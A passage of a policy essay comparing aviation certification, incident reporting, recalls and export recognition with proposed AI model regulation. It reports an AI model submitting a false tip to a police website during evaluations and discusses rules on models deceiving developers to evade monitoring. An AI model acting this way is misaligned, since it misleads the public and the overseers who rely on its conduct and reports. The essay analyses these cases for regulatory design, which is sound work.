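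The cars kept running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). In Waymo's own analysis of over 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If that is roughly right, a complete ban could have caused more injuries than it prevented, because many passengers would have travelled with human drivers instead. But a low average crash rate does not show that the cars can handle a closed freeway, so the limit was also reasonable.

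California had gone further in October 2023, when it suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a rival company. A Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian after another vehicle knocked her into its path, and state officials said the company had not told them everything about the crash. Regulators can more easily accept a narrow limit if they trust the company to report what happens afterward.

The freeway limit works because the problem occurred on one kind of road and anyone can see whether a car is on a freeway. Some limits on AI systems are equally clear. If the email agent starts making mistaken payments, its certifier can order the developer to disconnect the payment tool and leave the rest running. A fault in the model's general behaviour is harder to confine, because an agent that deceives people when it cannot finish a task may do so with any tool.

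The June directive was also written as a limit, restricting only foreign nationals, but it became a ban because Anthropic had no quick way to identify them. A certifier could avoid this by asking developers to show, before approval, that they can restrict a model by country, type of customer, tool or subject.

### What developers must report

The authority can limit or withdraw approval only if it learns that something has gone wrong. Existing AI laws require developers to report some incidents, but these are much more serious than those on the FAA's list of reportable events.

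| Rule | What it covers | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| FAA | 13 listed occurrences, and defects that could cause them | 24 hours |
| California | Deaths or injuries from stolen weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York | Largely the same events | 72 hours |
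| EU code of practice for the most powerful models | Serious incidents | 2 days for major disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |

The EU AI Act places a separate reporting duty on providers of high-risk systems. They generally have 15 days to report, and less time for deaths and widespread disruption. They will not have to comply until the postponed high-risk rules begin in December 2027.

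California's rule on deception is the closest equivalent to aviation's reporting of defects that have not yet hurt anyone. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. But it excludes deception in tests designed to bring it out, and it does not cover a model that deceives or harms outsiders on a smaller scale.

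### The false police tip

In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was one of several unintended actions on real websites that Anthropic disclosed on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. The police system marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little damage. But Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*.

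None of the deadlines in the table would clearly have helped, because nobody died or was injured and one false tip is far from a catastrophe. Even if the law had covered the incident, a deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident doesn't limit how long discovery takes, so a developer that never reads its logs could still comply fully.

A better rule would require developers to look for incidents as well as report them. For example, it could require them to review every test with live internet access within two days, and to notify the owner of any outside system that a model had used without permission. The rule would have to list reportable incidents precisely, as the FAA does, because a service with hundreds of millions of users could otherwise overwhelm the regulator with trivial complaints. Confidential reporting for employees, like NASA's system for pilots, would help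 the regulator learn about incidents that a company is reluctant to disclose.

Anthropic said the incidents had minimal impact but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This resembles grounding an aircraft, except that the company imposed the suspension on itself and can decide alone when to lift it.

### Recalling a model

An authority can withdraw an online model quickly because every request goes through computers the developer controls. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported the shutdown at 12:25 a.m., about seven hours after the government's letter arrived. The Commerce Department needed only one company's cooperation, whereas the FAA needs many owners to cooperate when it grounds a fleet.

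Withdrawing a model this quickly can harm customers. An airliner is safe once it is grounded, but patients may miss treatment if a hospital's scheduling system suddenly loses its model. Anthropic's older models stayed available in June, so many customers could switch to them. A certifier could require a similar fallback for any system that people depend on, and test it before approval.

Withdrawing approval is harder to enforce once a model's weights are published, because each downloaded copy works without the developer. The FAA keeps a register of aircraft owners, but nobody keeps one of who has copies of a model. The government could order websites to remove the weights and cloud companies to stop running the model. That would stop most businesses from using it, but not a criminal group with a copy on its own machines or a company in a country that ignored the order.

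A certifier could require a developer to offer a model only as an online service for several months, and to report incidents, before publishing its weights. If a serious fault appeared, the developer could still switch the model off. The delay would hold back researchers who need the weights, and some dangers would appear only after people had retrained the model. But it would provide some experience of real use before the developer took the irreversible step of publishing the weights.

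## Export and recognition between countries

A government's approval of a product applies only in its own territory, so a European airline that wants to buy an American airliner needs European officials to accept the design. Aviation authorities have spent about eighty years working out how to accept foreign designs without repeating all of each other's work.

### The duty to recognise certificates

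The 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation led in 1947 to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency that sets minimum standards but does not certify aircraft. Article 33 of the treaty, quoted in ICAO's *Enhancing Regulatory Capacity Through Recognition of Equivalence*, requires member countries to recognise an airworthiness certificate from an aircraft's country of registration if the requirements behind it at least match ICAO's minimum standards. An airliner registered in Kenya can therefore land in Paris without French inspectors first checking its design. An American appeals court relied on this duty when it ruled against the FAA for barring foreign-registered DC-10s.

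Article 33 is less useful to a manufacturer. A French airline that buys a new Boeing normally registers it in France, so the aircraft needs a French airworthiness certificate, which depends on a design approval from EASA. Article 33 does not oblige EASA to accept the FAA's type certificate in place of its own.

In a process called validation, the importing country's aviation authority reviews part of the exporting authority's work and then issues its own type certificate. It concentrates on novel features, rules that differ between the two countries, and subjects where it has particular safety concerns. The FAA's *Transport Airplanes* page lists the rule differences and subjects of concern for several countries.

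In bilateral agreements, aviation authorities set out in advance how far each will rely on the other. According to the FAA's *Bilateral Agreements*, the United States signs these agreements only with countries whose aircraft industries have products to export to it. The other country's foreign ministry sends a diplomatic note, the FAA carries out a technical assessment, and the process usually takes three to seven years. A manufacturer in a country without an agreement generally cannot export an aircraft directly to the United States for use under a standard airworthiness certificate.

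The agreement with China took longer. The United States and China signed the general agreement in 2005 but the detailed airworthiness procedures only in October 2017, according to AIN's *U.S., China Take Step Forward in Cert Cooperation* (2017). Their agreement shows that countries don't have to be allies to recognize each other's certifications.

### The export certificate

Validation covers the design, but the importing country may also want evidence about each aircraft. The FAA can provide this in an export certificate of airworthiness, which states that the aircraft matched its approved design and was in a condition for safe operation when the FAA or its delegate examined it. The certificate doesn't authorise flight. American law doesn't require one for export, according to the FAA's *Issuance of Export Airworthiness Approvals Under 14 CFR Part 21 Subpart L* (2026), but the importing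 country's law may.

The importing country can accept an aircraft that doesn't meet every requirement. Suppose an airliner has a temporary extra fuel tank for its delivery flight. The exporter describes the difference in writing, and the FAA sends the description to the importing country's aviation authority. The FAA issues the export certificate only after that authority accepts the difference in writing, and it lists the difference on the certificate as an exception. A contract between the seller and the airline doesn't count as acceptance, because the importing country's government must make the decision.

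AI certification could use the same procedure. If the email agent passed its leak test in English and French but not in Polish, the certifier could list Polish as an exception. Poland's regulator could then refuse the agent or ask for more tests, while Ireland's might accept it as is.

### March 2019

When EASA validated the 737 MAX, it concentrated on the new engines, electronically controlled wing spoilers and cockpit displays. It did not look closely at MCAS, the software behind the two crashes. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) explains that nobody had adequately flagged the system to the agency as new or critical. EASA finished its validation in March 2017, the same month the FAA certified the aircraft.

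Revised procedures signed that September allowed the FAA and EASA to accept more of each other's approvals without technical involvement, according to the safety magazine ISHN. After the first crash, in October 2018, EASA endorsed the FAA's emergency directive on the day the FAA issued it.

After the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, on March 10, 2019, EASA and several other regulators acted before the FAA. China grounded its 737 MAX aircraft on March 11. Indonesia, Singapore and others followed, and on March 12 EASA suspended all 737 MAX flights in Europe, including those by foreign airlines. The FAA's acting head said the agency had no basis for grounding the aircraft, then ordered it grounded a day later. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019), he cited new evidence from the wreckage that the crashes were similar. The South China Morning Post's *China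 taking lead to ground Boeing 737 MAX 8 signals challenge* presented China's early move as a challenge to American authority over aviation worldwide.

EASA spent more than 20 months on its own review. Its pilots flew the aircraft and tried out failures in simulators, and its engineers examined the rest of the flight control system for weaknesses like those in MCAS. Among other things, the review led to these results:

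- A fault in one bundle of wires could have moved the tail surface without a command. The original certification should have eliminated this risk, and Boeing had to separate the wires.
- Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise certain autopilot problems in half a second. EASA assumed one second and raised the minimum height for using the autopilot accordingly.
- Boeing had not suitably tested how sensor failures would affect a type of high-precision approach. EASA's own simulator tests did not fully support allowing these approaches, so it prohibited them.

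EASA still cooperated with the FAA, Canada and Brazil throughout. It relied partly on their tests of one failure because the pandemic limited its access to Boeing's simulator. It cleared the 737 Max in January 2021, after the other three. EASA's director, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament that the 2011 agreement with the United States had gradually reduced the agency's part in FAA-approved projects, and that EASA would now be more independent, according to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021).

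EASA's first review failed partly because the agency mainly examined the areas others had identified. An AI regulator that accepted a foreign certificate could likewise miss a dangerous new ability if the developer had described it as a small improvement. A recognition agreement for AI should therefore give the importing regulator the full test records and the right to run some tests of its own choosing.

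### Assuring a buyer or denying an adversary

Governments require approval before export to assure the buyer that a product is safe or to keep a capability away from an adversary. The FAA's export certificate serves only the first purpose. It expressly does not cover compliance with other agencies' export restrictions, so the seller of an aircraft may need both the certificate and an export licence.

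Certification can show that a product is safe for its buyer to use, while export controls keep dangerous capabilities from adversaries. The Commerce Department's June 2026 directive on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 served the second purpose. A product can easily satisfy one and fail the other. An email agent that leaks contracts but cannot break into a network gives an adversary nothing useful, but no buyer should trust it. A model that is excellent at breaking into networks and always obeys its user might be safe for a bank to use and still be too dangerous to sell to a hostile army.

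The two purposes also call for different procedures. A buyer benefits from published standards and test results, while an official trying to deny a capability may want to keep both secret. Assurance makes a foreign product easier to depend on, but the power to cut off supply works against this. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France warned that the United States would damage its own AI companies, and the economies building on their models, if it could cut off access overnight, The National Law Review reported. Froman writes in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that foreign buyers are left to choose between American models that they could lose at any time and domestic and open models, largely Chinese, that are a step behind and carry risks of their own.

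The US government has mostly used export rules to restrict other countries' access to advanced AI. A January 2025 rule required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models anywhere in the world. The government stopped enforcing it that May but did not revoke it. A new rule did so in November 2026, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*. The new rule requires a licence to export advanced chips to a foreign data centre that might supply large amounts of computing power to companies in restricted countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions. These rules don't assess reliability, so a hospital in Jakarta couldn't use them to judge whether an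 American model is reliable.

### What the EU requires of foreign suppliers

The EU AI Act applies to any company that puts a model or system on the European market, wherever the company is based. It also covers foreign providers and users of AI systems if the output is used in the EU. Non-EU developers of general-purpose models must appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps the technical documents and answers the AI Office's questions. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from this requirement unless the model is among the most powerful.

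Developers of general-purpose models need no approval before release, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model, and order its developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An American developer can therefore launch a model in Europe and the United States on the same day, but may later have to defend it to the Commission.

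If the EU signs an agreement with another country, the Act also provides that assessment bodies there may carry out the outside assessments it requires for some high-risk systems. An agreement with Canada, for example, would spare a Canadian company from hiring a European assessor. But providers assess most high-risk systems themselves, so there is usually no outside certificate for another country to recognise.

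### China's registration system

China requires approval before launch. Under rules in force since August 15, 2023, a company offering a generative AI service to the Chinese public must carry out a security assessment and register the service if it could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The company files with its provincial internet regulator, which passes the application to the Cyberspace Administration of China. Research and internal company use fall outside the rules if the public has no access.

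A technical document from February 2024 set out what the assessment should measure, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering the risks. It must meet these targets, among others:

| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Required result |
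|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the service should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

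The last target is a sensible one for any certifier to copy, because it stops a company from passing by making its service refuse everything. The other targets are lenient by the standards of engineering safety, since a service can give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass.

The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024 and 611 by November 2025. A product built on a registered model can go through a simpler local procedure, so the same model doesn't need a full assessment each time. Under the 2024 document, companies that build on someone else's foundation model must use a registered one, which keeps out foreign models whose developers haven't applied. The regulator can also have foreign services that break the rules blocked.

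China has shown that a government can approve hundreds of AI services before launch. Its scheme gives a foreign buyer little assurance, though, because the test a chatbot must pass to be registered is designed largely to control what it says to people in China. The test's other four groups of risks cover discrimination, commercial violations, infringements of people's rights, and services that need especially accurate answers. None is devoted to biological weapons, hacking or loss of control.

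### First steps towards a shared certificate

No AI certificate has the international standing of an airworthiness certificate. Joint testing by national institutes is the closest thing to a foundation for one. In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes jointly tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for general knowledge, a tendency to invent answers, and performance in several languages. In 2025, a larger group of institutes tested AI agents in several languages for risks including fraud and leaks of sensitive information.

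These exercises help show whether testers in different countries get the same result from the same model, and recognition makes little sense until they do. Differences in method can produce very different results, as they did when Anthropic and UK AISI tested Mythos 5.1. If two countries' institutes differed that much, neither could safely rely on the other's certificate.

On September 17, 2026, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, wrote that AI may eventually need a safety regime similar to civil aviation's, though more research and testing must come first. In the Straits Times article *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*, Alan Tan, who teaches aviation law at the National University of Singapore, says a UN treaty and an agency like ICAO could come in time, but only if the United States and China take the lead. Dennis Yap, who runs a Singaporean AI start-up, told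 the newspaper he thinks both countries trust Singapore enough for it to act as a neutral tester.

An agency modelled on ICAO could write minimum standards and rules for investigating incidents, and leave each country to certify models. A more basic obstacle, Tan points out, is that governments disagree about how much priority to give AI safety, whereas nobody disputes the need for safe aircraft. President Trump has rejected calls to slow AI development, and China has warned against "fearmongering". Jonathan Zhang of the Singapore AI Association is more optimistic and expects real agreement on global rules within the decade. Aviation took 25 years to get from its first international convention, in 1919, to the Chicago treaty.

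Britain has proposed a less demanding arrangement. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. These are principles, and a certificate would still need an agreed test and a threshold for passing it. A shared duty to disclose incidents would be useful even without a certificate, because a fault in a model sold in forty countries may show up first in any of them.

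### The American export programme

The United States promotes its AI abroad through a programme that could easily have included a safety certificate. Groups of companies offer foreign buyers a complete package of hardware, data systems, models, security measures and applications. The Commerce Department received 78 applications by the deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026). On November 16 it named the first 33 groups, including one led by Salesforce (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). The programme now uses "SI", for super intelligence, in place of "AI".

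American diplomats will offer the chosen packages to foreign governments and companies. The groups behind the packages can get faster review of their export licence applications and priority referrals for federal finance, but neither a licence nor finance is guaranteed. Since November 30, companies have also been able to apply with a partial package for a single deal.

The selection criteria in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) require applicants to describe their privacy and security measures and name the cybersecurity standards these follow. At least 51% of the hardware's value should normally come from the United States, and the company that owns a closed model must normally be at least 51% American. The criteria do not require tests of how the model behaves, a safety case or a certificate from an outside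 evaluator.

The notice nevertheless describes the result as a menu of "vetted" packages. A foreign health ministry might reasonably assume that American officials had checked whether the model gives safe medical advice, when they had actually checked whether the sale served the national interest. The department could correct this with little effort by requiring each group to give buyers an independent evaluation of its model that lists any exceptions, as an aircraft's export certificate does.

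### Openly published Chinese models

Every arrangement described so far depends on a seller who needs permission or wants help. A Chinese developer that publishes a model's weights may need neither. China's registration rules apply to services offered to the public in China, so they don't give a foreign company any assurance about weights it downloads and runs itself. The American export programme excludes Chinese open-weight models from its official packages but doesn't otherwise restrict them.

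Chinese models are already widely used. In mid-2026, they handled about 61% of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, according to The National Law Review. Alibaba's Qwen models had passed one billion downloads, and about 40% of new models adapted from others on Hugging Face were based on them. In July, the US government's testers at CAISI judged GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, about as capable overall as an American model released some six months earlier. That gap is long enough for a regulator to study the American model before a comparable Chinese one appears, but only if the regulator starts as soon as the American model comes out.

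Even national projects meant to reduce dependence on foreign AI have used Chinese models. Singapore's SEA-LION and the United Arab Emirates' K2 Think are both built on Alibaba's Qwen. Unlike a company that converts a certified airliner, the makers of these models have no original certificate to rely on, and they may know little about how Alibaba trained Qwen.

The EU has the broadest legal claim over such developers. The duties it imposes on developers of the most powerful models apply even if the weights are free, and the Commission could fine a Chinese developer that ignored them. Collecting the fine would be hard if the developer had no business in Europe, and a recall order would not remove the copies already on European computers. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls work only at particular chokepoints,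 because developers lose control of the weights once they release them.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and promised to publish the model's weights by July 27. Eleven days is too short for most serious faults to come to light, and once the weights are published, the developer can no longer switch the model off.

But in one respect, it is easier to assure buyers about these models than about closed ones. Any outside institute can download GLM-5.2 and test it for as long as it likes, whereas it would need the developer's cooperation to examine a closed model's weights. The institute could then publish a certificate containing the results and a digital fingerprint of the exact weights, so that a hospital could check that its own copy was the one tested. A government could require this certificate from hospitals, banks, its own departments and cloud companies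 that rent out the model. It could find and penalise these organisations even if it could not do the same to the developer.

A scheme like this would protect the patients of a hospital that follows the rules, but it would not stop a criminal from downloading the same model file and using it to attack the hospital. The hospital needs better defences against such attacks whether or not the model is certified.
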